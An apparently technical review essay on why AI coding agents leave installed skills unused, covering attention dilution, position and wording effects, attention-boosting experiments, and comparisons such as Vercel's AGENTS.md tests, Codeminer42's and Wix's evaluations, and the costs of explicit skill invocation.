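Attention weights sum to one, so their average across n tokens is always 1/n. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that as this average falls, it becomes progressively harder for a model to concentrate on the few relevant tokens. The greater difficulty doesn't follow from the lower average, because the average is the same whether a head spreads its attention evenly or puts 99% of it on one tool description.

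Anthropic describes an "attention budget" that every new token depletes. It argues that a model must relate n² pairs of tokens in a context of n tokens, and that training data contains more short texts than long ones. It expects performance to decline gradually as the context grows rather than fail suddenly at some length. The account is plausible, but Anthropic does not test it.

### How far a trained model can compensate

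Veličković and colleagues proved that if attention scores have fixed upper and lower limits, the weight of every token must shrink towards zero as the text grows. They also showed that scores in ordinary language models have such limits, so dilution is unavoidable once the text is long enough.

The length at which this becomes a problem depends on the spread, the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores, so the proof doesn't give a single figure. The researchers gave Gemma 2B, a small Google model, about 4,000 tokens of code and found an average spread of 5.7, with individual heads ranging from 2.3 to 14.8. If those spreads stayed the same among 200,000 other tokens, a head with the average spread could give a 30-token description at most about 4% of its attention, while the head with the largest spread could give it over 99%. A few heads with large spreads could therefore keep a description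 usable at lengths where most heads give it little attention.

In a separate experiment, Veličković and colleagues trained a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. Sharpening its attention weights raised accuracy at 1,024 items only to 57.7%. However, the head had trained only on short sets, so it had no chance to learn to compensate for dilution in longer ones.

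Training can change how a model distributes its attention. In *FocuSFT* (2026), 13.5% of a model's attention went to the content of the context after standard fine-tuning, compared with 41.4% after a method designed to counter dilution. Much of the rest normally goes to the first few tokens, called "attention sinks", because each head's attention weights must sum to one even when nothing in the context is relevant to that head. A skill or tool description can therefore receive a small share of attention even when other text has not outcompeted it.

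Models can also ignore part of the context. With the method in *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), models switched between attending to everything and attending to selected parts, and attended to about 49 to 63% of the usual number of tokens at every context length. In the formula, halving n has the same effect as raising d by ln 2, or about 0.7. That offsets a doubling of the text, but offsetting a hundredfold increase would require raising d by about 4.6.

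*Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) kept only the tokens with the most attention at each head and checked whether the model's predictions held up. The number of tokens needed grew with the length of the context, but more slowly than the context did. Some of this growth may reflect the additional useful information in longer texts rather than competition from irrelevant tokens.

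### Position and wording

A passage's position also affects how well a model uses it. In the best-known study of this, *Lost in the Middle* (2024), models answered questions about a set of documents. Kutomanov reports that they were most accurate when the relevant document was at the very beginning or end of the input, and clearly less accurate when it was in the middle.

Chen (2026), in *Looking Is Not Picking*, found the same pattern in the attention that four small open models gave to tool definitions. The correct tool received more attention than the average wrong one, by 0.045 when it came first in a list of six, 0.027 in the middle and 0.041 at the end. The models still chose the right tool almost every time in all three positions, so this gap can shrink by 40% without changing which tool a model chooses.

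Harnesses usually put the skill list near the start of the context, which should help, but the list gets farther from the latest messages as a session goes on. Order within the list might matter too. Kutomanov reports that Jaroslawicz and colleagues found that models broke instructions in the last third of a list more often than those in the first third, and that the difference was largest with 150 to 200 instructions.

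A fact's wording may matter more than its position in the text. Kutomanov describes NoLiMa, a benchmark in which models must find a fact in a long text when the question and the fact share no words. With 32,000 tokens of text, 11 of 13 models scored less than half their scores on short texts. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

In the formula, a poor match in wording means a lower d. Suppose the header skill's description scores 5 points above the rest when the user asks about headers, but only 3 points above when the user says the site forgets which language visitors prefer. With 2,000 other tokens, the description's share of attention falls from 69% to 23%. Making the rest of the context about 7.4 times as long (e^2) would cause the same drop. A vague request in a short session could therefore be as hard to match to a skill as a clear request in a long one.

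### Longer input without competing text

Longer input can also hurt a model's performance when nothing in it competes for attention. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put filler between the information and the question in short mathematics, general knowledge and programming problems. They first checked that the models could still find the information by asking them to repeat it word for word. With the input extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B did this perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy in answering the questions fell by 24.2%.

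The researchers then made the filler less distracting by replacing the essays with blank space. In a further test, they blocked attention to the filler altogether, so the model could attend only to the information and the question, as in the short version. Accuracy still fell on every task once there were 30,000 blocked tokens.

| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, 30,000 blocked tokens | Mistral 7B, no filler | Mistral 7B, 30,000 blocked tokens |
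|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Dilution can't be the cause here, because n is the same as in the short version. The only remaining difference is that the blocked tokens still put the question farther from the information. Models encode the distance between tokens, and they may handle large distances poorly if those distances were rare in training.

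Du and colleagues conclude that length alone lowers accuracy, however far the information is from the question. They base this on another test, in which the filler came first and the information stayed right next to the question. Accuracy fell there too, by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. But the filler in that test was blank space that the models could attend to, so it could still dilute their attention. The earlier test removed this competition for attention but kept the distance, so neither test removed both.

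The effect was usually smaller in the larger of the five models tested, all of which are now old. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points in mathematics, 3 in programming and 1 on multiple-choice questions, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points in mathematics. Claude lost 68 points on the multiple-choice questions but about 5 or 6 on the other tasks, which suggests that length was not the only cause of the larger drop.

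Du and colleagues shortened the input by having Mistral copy out the information it needed, then solve the problem from that copy without the long text. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the original input, its math score rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. Preselection similarly shortens the input when it gives an agent five skills instead of a thousand.

### Competition from similar text

The formula assumes all other text scores the same, but text that resembles the relevant passage draws much more attention. Suppose the list also contains five other skills for web servers. Each has a 30-token description that scores one point less than the header skill's. With 2,000 ordinary tokens in the context, adding those 150 tokens cuts the header skill's share of attention from 69% to 30%. Adding 150 ordinary tokens instead would cut it only to 67%.

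Models have trouble with similar items even when the length of the text stays the same. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), Wang and Sun gave models a text that repeatedly updated the value of each name, then asked for each name's last value. According to Kutomanov's summary, accuracy fell by a similar amount each time the number of outdated values doubled. It declined in the same way when models had to track more names in a text of fixed length. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two names but was right less than 5% of the time with 46. Larger models did better, while a longer context window made no significant difference.

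Psychologists call this proactive interference, in which earlier material interferes with recalling later material. In one respect, the task is harder than choosing a skill, because the outdated values match the name as well as the latest one does. Skill descriptions normally differ in meaning, so the task is more like choosing from a library with several versions of the same skill.

The formula also gives skill authors a reason to write long descriptions. If a description grew from 30 tokens to 200 and every added token matched the request equally well, its share of attention among 20,000 other tokens would rise from 18% to 60%. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) found a similar effect with repeated words. In three models that write text from left to right, a repeated block received more attention in total as it grew, although each word in it received less. *@skills* (Yin, Li and colleagues,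 2026), which proposes a way to use skills without permanently listing them, reports that one popular skill from the payments company Stripe has about 150 words of conditions for when to use it. But a description that gains attention takes it from the others, so if every author did the same, the advantage would largely disappear and the list would be several times as long.

### Does more attention make a model follow an instruction?

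Researchers can change a model's attention directly while it runs. In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) added a constant to the score of every instruction token in all heads and layers, which is the same as raising d. On 15 tasks with Llama 3 8B, this did at least as well as stating the instruction normally or using several other steering methods. When the constant was too large, the model neglected details it needed from the user's question.

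SpotLight, a method from *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025), adds ln(target / current share) to an instruction's attention scores only when the instruction's share of the attention is below a target. In the example with 200,000 other tokens, the current share is 2.2%. With a target of 10%, SpotLight would add about 1.5 and bring the share to 9.3%. This is slightly below the target because raising the instruction's scores also raises the total used to calculate its share. An extreme target made the model's answers incoherent.

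These experiments show that attention affects whether models follow instructions, but not that too little attention caused the original failures. A large enough increase in attention can overcome a failure that had another cause.

Chen had three small open models choose among a few tools in 300 tasks each, and they chose wrongly 198 times. In 80% of those failures, the correct tool had received more attention than any other, compared with the 21% expected if a tool were picked at random. The correct tool had received less attention than the chosen one in only 10% of the failures. Chen then tried several ways to correct the choices.

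| Change | Wrong choices corrected | Right choices spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Put the correct tool first in the list | 18% | 5% |
| List the correct tool twice | 17% | 4% |
| Add 8 to the attention scores of the correct tool | 91% | 3% |
| Shift the model's internal state towards the correct tool | 91% | 2% |
| Make the correct tool's name more likely in the output | 59% | 0% |

Chen concludes that the models had registered the right tool but failed to choose it. The success of the attention boost is weak evidence against this, because adding 8 to a score multiplies its effect by e^8, or nearly 3,000. That would offset a 3,000-fold increase in competing text, and these lists had only about five tools, so the boost did far more than undo dilution. It was also too strong for normal use. When the models wrote their tool calls freely, it cut the share of correct names from 93% to 20%, while a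 boost of 2 corrected 67% of the failures and turned 4% of the successes into failures.

Chen based the 80% figure on attention averaged over layers and heads, even though the boost worked best in the last quarter of the layers and did harm in the first half. The average could hide a lack of attention in the few heads that decide the choice.

A token's influence also depends on its value, which the head multiplies by the attention weight. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) makes this point about prompts in which the user contradicts the system prompt. In the example it examines, the model followed the user, and its attention concentrated on the user's text. That fits an attention-based explanation better than Chen's results do, but it is a single example with two conflicting instructions.

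Training, as well as length, affects how much attention an instruction gets. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, fine-tuned seven models on recordings of agents at work and measured their attention on the same 500 examples per environment throughout. Attention to the task description generally fell during training, while attention to the agent's latest observation rose. The text never changed, so dilution can't explain the shift. The researchers suggest that the models learned to predict the next action from what had just happened.

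Agents can act this way even without a usable task. When the same researchers replaced the task with "xxxx" and let the model ask for clarification, GPT-5.6 Sol still acted in 81% of responses in a simulated household and 95% in a simulated shop. A coding agent that has just opened a file may similarly go on to edit it without returning to the skill list. But Liu, Lin and colleagues did not test skills, and they warn that less direct attention to information doesn't prove that a model has lost it, because later tokens can carry it forward.

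### How well dilution fits missed skills

Yin and colleagues argue that an agent can reliably open fewer than a hundred skills unprompted, because of dilution and the growing distance between the skill list and the latest request. They call their evidence suggestive and say that nobody had yet run a controlled test of how reliability changes with the number of installed skills. They rely partly on the original IFScale results, which newer models have far surpassed. Several of them work at SylphAI, whose coding agent uses the system they propose.

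The experiment in *Lost in Implicit Routing* (Liu et al.) allows a better test. Without distractors, an average run used about 485,000 input tokens, or about 12,000 per call if we assume 40 calls. Adding a list of 1,000 distractors raises the figure to about 48,000 per call. With d = 5, the formula predicts that the share of attention on one relevant 30-token entry falls from 27% to 8.5%.

Attention dilution predicts the same fall in recall whether the added text is readable or not. In the placeholder test, however, recall fell from 74% to 64% with unreadable entries and to 19% with readable ones. By these figures, length explains about 10 of the 55 points lost with readable entries, though it could be somewhat more because the relevant skills stood out among the placeholders.

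Dilution can account for these results if some competing text draws more attention than other text. If the readable descriptions scored 2 points higher than ordinary text, the relevant skill's share of attention would fall to 1.6% instead of 8.5%. Placeholders would have no such effect, because they match nothing the agent is doing. On this view, competing text still does harm by drawing attention away from the skill, but the harm depends on how relevant the text appears, not on how much of it there is. This would also fit McMillan's null result for instruction files of different lengths, if most of the added lines had little to do with the rule.

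When they only had to choose skills, the same models named most of the relevant ones in the full list, so length alone does not explain why agents leave skills unused. Attention could still differ between the two jobs, because a model that only has to choose may produce queries that match skill descriptions better than those of an agent working out its next command. If that raised d from 5 to 7, the relevant entry's share of attention among 48,000 tokens would rise from 8.5% to 41%.

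Some misses seem to happen even after the model has attended to the relevant information, as when GLM-5 planned to load three skills and opened one. In a similar case from Liu, Lin and colleagues, a model correctly restated that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) found that such failures are common with tools. In a condition that suggested the correct tools, three models failed 138 scenarios, and the main error in 59 of these was a call the model never made. When an agent wrongly decided whether to make a call, the correct tool had usually been suggested at that same step.

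### What a direct test would need to show

None of these studies measured attention in an agent that had skills available but didn't open them. Chen's models had to name a tool, so they didn't have the option of working without one. More generally, *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) concludes that the internal causes of agents' failures in realistic settings are still largely unknown.

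A direct test would use an open model, because researchers can't see the attention weights of closed ones. They would measure how much attention the model gives the relevant skill's entry just before each action, and compare runs of the same task in which the agent opened the skill with runs in which it didn't. If dilution is responsible, attention to the entry should fall as the list grows, and for lists of the same length, it should be lower in the runs where the agent missed the skill. Readable distractors should also lower it more than placeholders do. If attention is just as high in the runs where the agent missed the skill, the problem would lie in how the model used the information.

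Measuring attention would not be enough to show that dilution is the cause, because an agent that has already chosen another approach may attend less to the skill as a result. Researchers would also have to change the attention. With a long list, they could raise the relevant entry's share only to the level it had with a short list. In the formula, offsetting an increase from 12,000 to 48,000 equal competitors requires raising d by ln 4, or about 1.4, far less than the 8 that Chen added. If agents then opened the skill about as often as they did with the short list, dilution would explain most of the loss. Lowering the share by the same amount in a short list should make them miss the skill.

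The experiment should also apply the same attention boost to irrelevant skills as a control. If agents opened those just as readily, the experiment would show only that boosting attention can force a choice, which Chen's boosts also showed.

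## Is calling a skill by name more reliable than letting the agent choose?

When someone tells an agent which skill to use, the agent nearly always opens it. Agents did so in at least 97% of runs in the medical tests by Hua and colleagues, and in more than 95% of cases in Vercel's tests. Telling an agent to use whichever skill is relevant is much less reliable, because the agent still has to choose. A skill can still fail after the agent opens it, either because the agent doesn't follow it or because its instructions are wrong.

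### How much each method leaves to the model

The methods range from leaving the whole choice to the model to forcing a call.

| Method | Example | What the model still decides |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses | The harness lists names and descriptions | Whether to open a skill, which one, and when |
| An instruction file tells it to use a skill | A line in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md | Whether to act on the line, and when; also which skill, if the line doesn't name one |
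| The user names the skill | A command in Claude Code or Codex | How to apply the skill |
| The harness inserts the skill's text | A subagent that starts with the skill loaded | How to apply the skill |
| The API forces a tool call | A setting in the harness's request to the model | What to put in the call, and what to do with the result |

In Claude Code, a user can type a slash and a skill's name, and the harness adds the text of SKILL.md to the conversation. The model doesn't have to match the request to a description, so it can't pass over the skill at that step. OpenAI's *Agent Skills* documentation describes how Codex users can do the same by picking the skill from a menu or typing a dollar sign and its name. The harness then inserts the full text itself, according to CSDN's *Codex Skill 执行机制*, a walkthrough of the Codex source code. An ordinary sentence such as "use the header skill"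 is less reliable than either method, because the model still has to act on it.

Claude Code uses the second method in one case. If a project or personal skill named "verify" or "simplify" is available when a session starts, Claude Code's built-in instructions tell the model to run it before each commit (the step that saves a set of changes to the project's history), unless the changes affect only documentation or tests. Anthropic introduced this in version 2.1.286. The instruction names the skill and when to use it, so it should be easier to follow than one that says to use skills when relevant. Anthropic gives no figures for how often the model complies.

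In either harness, a skill's author can also set it to run only when invoked explicitly. Anthropic recommends this for skills with side effects, such as one that publishes an application, because the model might otherwise publish it when the code looks ready. Since version 2.1.215, Anthropic has also reserved two of Claude Code's own skills, /verify and /code-review, for explicit invocation, so that users control when these slow checks run and use tokens. Claude Code also has the opposite setting, for background knowledge that would make little sense as a command. Users can't invoke such a skill by name, so its use depends on the model's choice.

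### Forcing a call through the API

Developers who build their own harness can force a tool call through the model provider's API. Anthropic's *Define tools* lists four options: the model can decide whether to call a tool, must call one of the tools, must call a particular tool, or cannot call any. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes equivalent options and one more, which limits the model to some of the listed tools.

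Most of Anthropic's newest models reject forced calls. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, trying to force a call returns an error with those two models and with Opus 5.5. *定义工具*, the Chinese edition of Anthropic's guide to defining tools, adds Sonnet 5.5 to the list. Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 still accept forced calls, but they make the call without reasoning first. With models that don't accept forced calls, a developer can only ask for the call, for instance by ending the request with "Use the get_weather tool in your response," and the model decides whether to make it.

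Forcing a tool call also doesn't guarantee that the agent opens the right skill. Claude Code has one tool that opens every skill, and the model fills in the skill's name as an argument, so a forced call could open the wrong one. In Codex, the agent opens a skill by reading a file with the shell tool, so a forced call could run any command.

A developer would also have to remove the requirement after the first call. Otherwise, the model would have to request another tool every time and could never finish with an answer. For a skill, inserting the text is simpler. Forcing a call makes more sense for a tool whose result the model can't produce itself, such as today's weather.

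### Vercel's comparison of skills and AGENTS.md

In January 2026, Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* compared four ways of giving a coding agent documentation for Next.js, the web framework Vercel develops. The tasks focused on functions that were new in Next.js 16 and missing from the models' training data, so an agent working from memory would tend to write outdated code. This makes these tasks a better test of unused skills than tasks a model can do unaided.

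The first group of runs had no documentation. The second had a skill containing the documentation, and the third had the same skill plus an instruction in AGENTS.md to use it. The fourth had no skill, but AGENTS.md held an index of the documentation. Vercel checked whether the resulting project built, passed linting (an automatic check of the code's style and common errors), and passed tests of its behaviour.

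| Set-up | Overall pass rate | Build | Lint | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% | 84% | 95% | 63% |
| Skill, agent chooses | 53% | 84% | 89% | 58% |
| Skill, with an instruction to use it | 79% | 95% | 100% | 84% |
| Index in AGENTS.md | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Agents left to choose opened the nextjs-doc skill in 44% of cases. When AGENTS.md included the instruction to "first explore the project structure, then invoke the nextjs-doc skill for documentation", they opened it in more than 95%.

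Results depended on whether agents explored the project or opened the skill first. When the instruction said only "You MUST invoke the skill", agents read the documentation first, kept close to its examples and missed details specific to the project. In one task, an agent had to store part of a page's output for reuse, which required changes to the page and to the project's configuration file. The agent that opened the skill first wrote the page correctly but missed the configuration, while the agent that explored first did both. The example shows that an instruction can get an agent to open a skill and still lead to worse work, but Vercel gives no pass rates for the two wordings, so the size of the difference is unclear.

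The index was 8 KB, cut from about 40 KB with no loss in the pass rate. Each line gave a folder and the names of the documentation files in it, which the agent could open when it needed them. At four characters per token, the index is about 2,000 tokens, and probably somewhat more because file paths take more tokens per character than ordinary English.

### How much Vercel's result supports

Vercel doesn't say how many tasks it used or which model it tested. Every percentage in the table is consistent with 19 tasks. If there were 19, agents passed 10 without documentation, 10 with the skill, 15 with the skill and the instruction, and all 19 with the index.

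Even with so few tasks, the index's advantage over no documentation is convincing, but its advantage over the instructed skill is not. In the first comparison, the index would have done better on nine tasks and worse on none. If the two set-ups were equally good, all nine differences would favor the same one only once in 256 times. In the second comparison, the index would have done better on four tasks and worse on none, and a result that one-sided would happen by chance one time in eight. Vercel repeated runs to reduce random variation but doesn't explain how it combined them.

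Vercel also suggests that an unused skill may distract the agent, because the test score was 58% with the skill and 63% without it, a difference of one task out of 19.

The unchanged overall score with the skill is also odd because agents opened the skill in 44% of cases, and it should have helped in some of them. If opening it had helped as much as it did in the runs with the instruction, the pass rate would have risen by about 12 points (26 × 0.44 / 0.95), or roughly two tasks. Chance could easily hide a gain that small. Agents may also have opened the skill mostly on tasks they would have passed anyway.

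The 56% may not come from the same tests. It isn't a possible result from 19 single runs, since 10 runs would be 53% and 11 would be 58%. Vercel reports the figure before explaining that its first suite had ambiguous requests and covered functions the models already knew, and that it then replaced those tests. If the 56% comes from the first suite, some of the agents that skipped the skill may not have needed it.

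Vercel says the index succeeds because it leaves the agent no decision to make. The information is in the context on every turn, and the agent doesn't have to choose whether to read the documentation or explore the project first. But this explanation fits the index better than the documentation it points to, because the agent still has to decide that a file is relevant and open it, much as it would with a skill.

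The two set-ups differed in at least three other ways. The index gave the model thousands of characters about what the documentation covers, while the skill's entry gave it only a name and a short description. The index also included the instruction "Prefer retrieval-led reasoning over pre-training-led reasoning", which means consulting the files instead of relying on memory. An agent with the index opened an ordinary file, which is a familiar action for a coding model. Any of these differences could have produced the higher score. A fairer test would put the same instruction beside the skill and give the skill's entry the same list of contents.

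Khatri compared always-present text with reference files and found no clear difference in success, but the comparison was too small to confirm or contradict Vercel's result.

Vercel has an interest in the outcome because it develops Next.js and supplies the command that installs the index. But it had expected skills to do better, so bias towards the index is less of a concern than the number of tasks.

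### A named skill and "the relevant skill"

In *Your AI Skills Setup Is Probably Wrong*, the software consultancy Codeminer42 tested an instruction almost identical to Vercel's, except that it didn't name a skill. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code worked through five short conversations about ordinary programming jobs, such as building an email checker and then fixing a bug in it. The installed skills covered working methods, such as writing tests before code and debugging systematically.

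The post criticizes Vercel for giving each agent only one request, because real users go back and forth, which gives a model more chances to recognize that a skill applies. The 51 runs it reports also appear to be single turns, 17 in each of the three set-ups that had skills. A fourth set-up had no skills and put equivalent guidelines directly in CLAUDE.md.

| Set-up | Turns in which the agent opened a skill | Jobs in which it wrote tests first |
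|---|---|---|
| Skills only | 1 of 17 | 1 of 4 |
| Skills, with an instruction to use "the relevant skill" | 5 of 17 | 3 of 4 |
| Skills, with a plugin that insists on using them | 10 of 17 | 4 of 4 |
| Guidelines in CLAUDE.md, no skills | Not applicable | 4 of 4 |

Codeminer42 gives the first three rates as 6%, 33% and 66%, dividing by 15 turns although its detailed results list 17. The Superpowers plugin uses a hook to add its instructions when the session starts.

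These rates are not quite invocation rates, because many turns continued work for which the agent had already opened a skill. Agents with the plugin opened skills in ten turns, mainly when the job changed, for instance from writing code to debugging. The other agents opened skills only in some of those same ten turns. If those ten turns were the ones that called for a skill, agents with the general instruction opened a skill in half of them, and agents with no instruction did so in one of the ten.

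Even half is far below the 95% Vercel reached by naming the skill. The name probably explains much of the gap. An agent told to "invoke the nextjs-doc skill" can do so directly, but one told to "invoke the relevant skill" has to compare descriptions first, a step agents tend to skip. Spence's tests also support this, since a simple instruction raised the rate only from 12 to 13 runs out of 22. The comparison between Vercel and Codeminer42 is loose, though, because their tasks, skills and possibly models differed. Isolating the effect of the name would require running the same tasks with both versions of the instruction.

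The effect of the general instruction also depended on what else was installed. In an earlier run with the same instruction, on a computer that had other plugins and skills, the agent opened a skill in only one of 16 turns, and it was the wrong skill.

The results on the main objection to Vercel are mixed. Longer conversations helped the plugin a great deal, raising skill use from about 10% of cases with single requests to well over half of the turns. They barely helped skills on their own, which agents never opened after a single request and opened once in 17 turns of conversation. Codeminer42 also ran 31 single-request tasks with React and Next.js. Agents with AGENTS.md passed 76 to 90% of them, which broadly confirms Vercel's result but falls short of its perfect score.

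The last column of the table is better evidence that skills are not an inferior way to deliver instructions. When agents opened the skills regularly, they wrote tests first as often as agents that had the guidelines in context throughout. This result comes from four jobs and one run of each conversation, and some turns ended early because the agent reached the 15-step limit.

### Putting the right skill in the context

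When Han and colleagues preloaded the right skill in Codex, the models that missed the most skills gained the most, but agents followed a skill no better than when they had opened it themselves. The table below gives a rough idea, based on the main SKILL-USE results, of how much models could gain from never missing a skill. The second column is each model's ordinary score in Codex, where a missed skill counts as zero. The third is its average over only the runs in which it opened the skill. That average estimates how the model would score if it never missed a skill, provided the tasks on which it missed one are no harder than the rest.

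| Model | Score in all runs | Score when it opened the skill | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.379 | 0.610 | 0.231 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.421 | 0.604 | 0.183 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.374 | 0.554 | 0.180 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.238 | 0.384 | 0.146 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.535 | 0.655 | 0.120 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.446 | 0.544 | 0.098 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.559 | 0.654 | 0.095 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.503 | 0.556 | 0.053 |

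Calling the skill by name could raise DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by more than half. It would do little for GPT-5.5, which already opened the skill in 97% of runs and lost most of its points afterwards. Han and colleagues say that GPT-5.5 and MiniMax-M3 in Codex read the skill and then skip parts of it. Even if it always opened the skill, no model would score above about 0.66.

In the medical tests by Hua and colleagues, by contrast, agents also used an opened skill better when the request told them to use it (about 85% of tasks right, against 64 to 69%). The results may differ because this request told the agent to apply the skill's steps as well as read it, while Han and colleagues only changed where the text appeared. Users who name a skill may get better results by also telling the agent to follow it.

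The medical tasks were also selected in a way that exaggerates the gain. Most were tasks that an agent had failed when left to decide whether to use the skill and completed when told to use it, and some of those results were probably luck. The experiment by Han and colleagues doesn't have this bias, but it measures how closely agents follow the skill, not whether their answers are right.

### Opening a skill that contains mistakes

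Calling a skill by name makes an agent depend more on the skill's quality. In *We Ran 250 AI Agent Evals*, the website-building company Wix compared skills with ordinary documentation. Agents built extensions for Wix sites or wrote scripts that used Wix's online services. They worked from the existing documentation, an improved version of it, or skills, and did each task three times with each source.

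| Tasks | Improved documentation | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Building extensions | 85% completed | 78% completed |
| Writing scripts | 80% completed | 80% completed |

In the runs with skills, agents building extensions had only the skills to work from. Agents writing scripts could also look up the documentation through Wix's MCP server, so their results don't isolate the effect of the skills. On the extension tasks, Wix found that small errors in the skills cancelled out their advantages. One skill's instructions were to build a component with a popular library, but the project was set up for Wix's own alternative. The agent followed the skill, ran into the mismatch and started again, using 94% more tokens than an agent with the improved documentation. The sample code in another skill lacked a line that the project needed to build, which increased token use by 39%. Where a skill matched the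 product, agents used 30 to 50% fewer tokens than with the documentation.

Wix also noticed that agents with a skill were less likely to look for a simpler solution because they kept to the prescribed method, while several agents with documentation found a shorter route. Vercel's agents similarly stuck too closely to the examples when they opened the skill first.

The comparison is biased towards the documentation, because Wix had improved it after studying where agents failed and doesn't report doing the same for the skills. With the original documentation, agents completed 67% of the extension tasks, 11 percentage points less than with skills. The sample was also modest. If the 250 runs were divided evenly among two kinds of task and three sources, each combination had about 42, and the gap between 85% and 78% is about three runs. The agents judged their own work, so the completion rates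 could be too high, and Wix gives the rate for the improved documentation as 87% in one place and 85% in another. It didn't report how often agents opened the skills.

The study therefore doesn't show that documentation is better than a skill, but its examples show why a developer should check a skill before making agents use it every time. An agent that has to use a faulty skill will run into the fault in every session, even though it might have done the job well without the skill.

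### What explicit invocation costs

To call a skill by name, someone has to know that it exists and think of using it. In the header example, a user who asks for code to read request headers could well think of the header skill. A user who only reports that the site forgets which language visitors prefer probably wouldn't, because the connection with headers isn't clear until someone looks at the code. The agent is also less likely to connect such a vague request with the skill's description, so users are least able to call a skill by name when automatic selection most needs help.

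This difficulty grows with the number of skills. If a job needs four, the user has to remember all of them, and a new team member may not know any. Claude Code and Codex have menus that list the installed skills, but the user still has to think to check them. When an agent runs unattended, someone must write the skill's name into the request in advance.

Typing a skill's name can also open the wrong skill when several share that name. If a user has a personal skill named "deploy" and the project has another, Anthropic specifies that the command runs the personal one. If a project has one version for the whole repository and another for a subfolder, the short name runs the repository-wide version. Claude Code then gives the model a list of the other versions and an instruction to open the one that matches the files it is working on, so the model still makes part of the choice.

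In Claude Code, the setting that reserves a skill for the user removes the skill's description from the context. This leaves more room for other skills, but the agent has no sign that the skill exists, so it can't suggest it to a user who has forgotten it. The setting also stops developers from preloading the skill into subagents and, since version 2.1.196, stops scheduled tasks from running it.

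Preloading a skill means nobody has to remember its name each time, but the skill takes up context whether or not the task needs it, and the harness resends its full text with every later call. According to the migration guide, Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of new input and $0.20 per million for text the provider has stored from an earlier call. At those prices, a skill of the recommended maximum length, 5,000 tokens, would add about 4 cents at the start and 10 cents over the next 100 calls, ignoring any extra charge for storing it. Twenty such skills would add about $2.80 over the same calls and fill a tenth of a million-token window.

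Preloading one skill that a project uses constantly costs little. The effect of preloading many skills on the agent's work is less certain. Han and colleagues inserted only the skill that fitted the task, so the agent did not have to choose. An agent with the full texts of twenty skills in its context would have to work out which of them applied, among up to 100,000 tokens of instructions. Preselecting skills can reduce that amount, but then another program makes the choice, and it can also miss the right skill.

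Vercel and Codeminer42 give much the same advice. Rules and knowledge that apply to most tasks should go in the instruction file, where the agent has them from the start, and skills should hold procedures that a user can call by name, such as upgrading to a new version of Next.js or preparing a release. This works when the user can easily tell when a procedure is needed. It doesn't help with skills like the one for reading headers, which few tasks need and a user may have no reason to name.

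## Can agents be made to use skills more without overusing them?

In small tests, agents have been made to use skills more without overusing them. When Spence told an agent in Claude Code to judge every skill before starting, the agent opened the right skills more often, and it opened none on five requests that needed none. After training, a small model that had to choose among 16 skills opened the correct one more than twice as often as before and misleading ones about a third as often. But instructions or rewards that encourage skill use in general can also increase needless use.

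### Two errors in one decision

An agent can leave a useful skill unopened, or it can open one that doesn't help. Both errors come from the same decision, so making an agent readier to open skills usually means fewer misses and more needless openings. A simple rule balances the two. The agent should open a skill when

p × G > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the chance that the skill applies, G is the gain if it does, and C is the loss if it doesn't, in tokens, time and mistakes.

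Suppose, using invented numbers, that the header skill saves 10 minutes of corrections when it applies and wastes 2 minutes when it doesn't.

| Chance that the skill applies | Expected gain | Expected cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.0 minutes | 1.4 minutes | Open it |
| 10% | 1.0 minute | 1.8 minutes | Leave it |

The break-even chance is C / (G + C), here 2/12, or about 17%. The agent should therefore open the skill whenever the chance that it applies is higher than that, even if it probably doesn't apply. If the model can nearly do the job unaided, so that the skill saves only 1 minute, the break-even chance rises to 67%.

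Under this rule, a skill applies only if it would improve the work, which is a stricter test than whether it covers the right subject.

### How often a relevant skill is needless

In *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents*, Guo, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra on 240 logic and medical calculation questions, each with a matching skill. The model answered every question twice, once with the skill's text in its context and once without.

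| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Right both times | 204 |
| Right only with the skill | 23 |
| Right only without the skill | 7 |
| Wrong both times | 6 |

A developer who saw only the runs with the skill might credit the skill with all 227 successes, although the model got 204 of those questions right without it.

In *Skill or Skip?*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 513 pairs of agent runs. Access to skills improved the outcome in 13.5% of pairs, worsened it in 8.4% and made no clear difference in the rest. The effect depended on the model. On one function-calling benchmark, skills improved the outcome for Qwen3-14B in 17% of pairs and worsened it in 5%, while for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite they improved it in 4% and worsened it in 13%.

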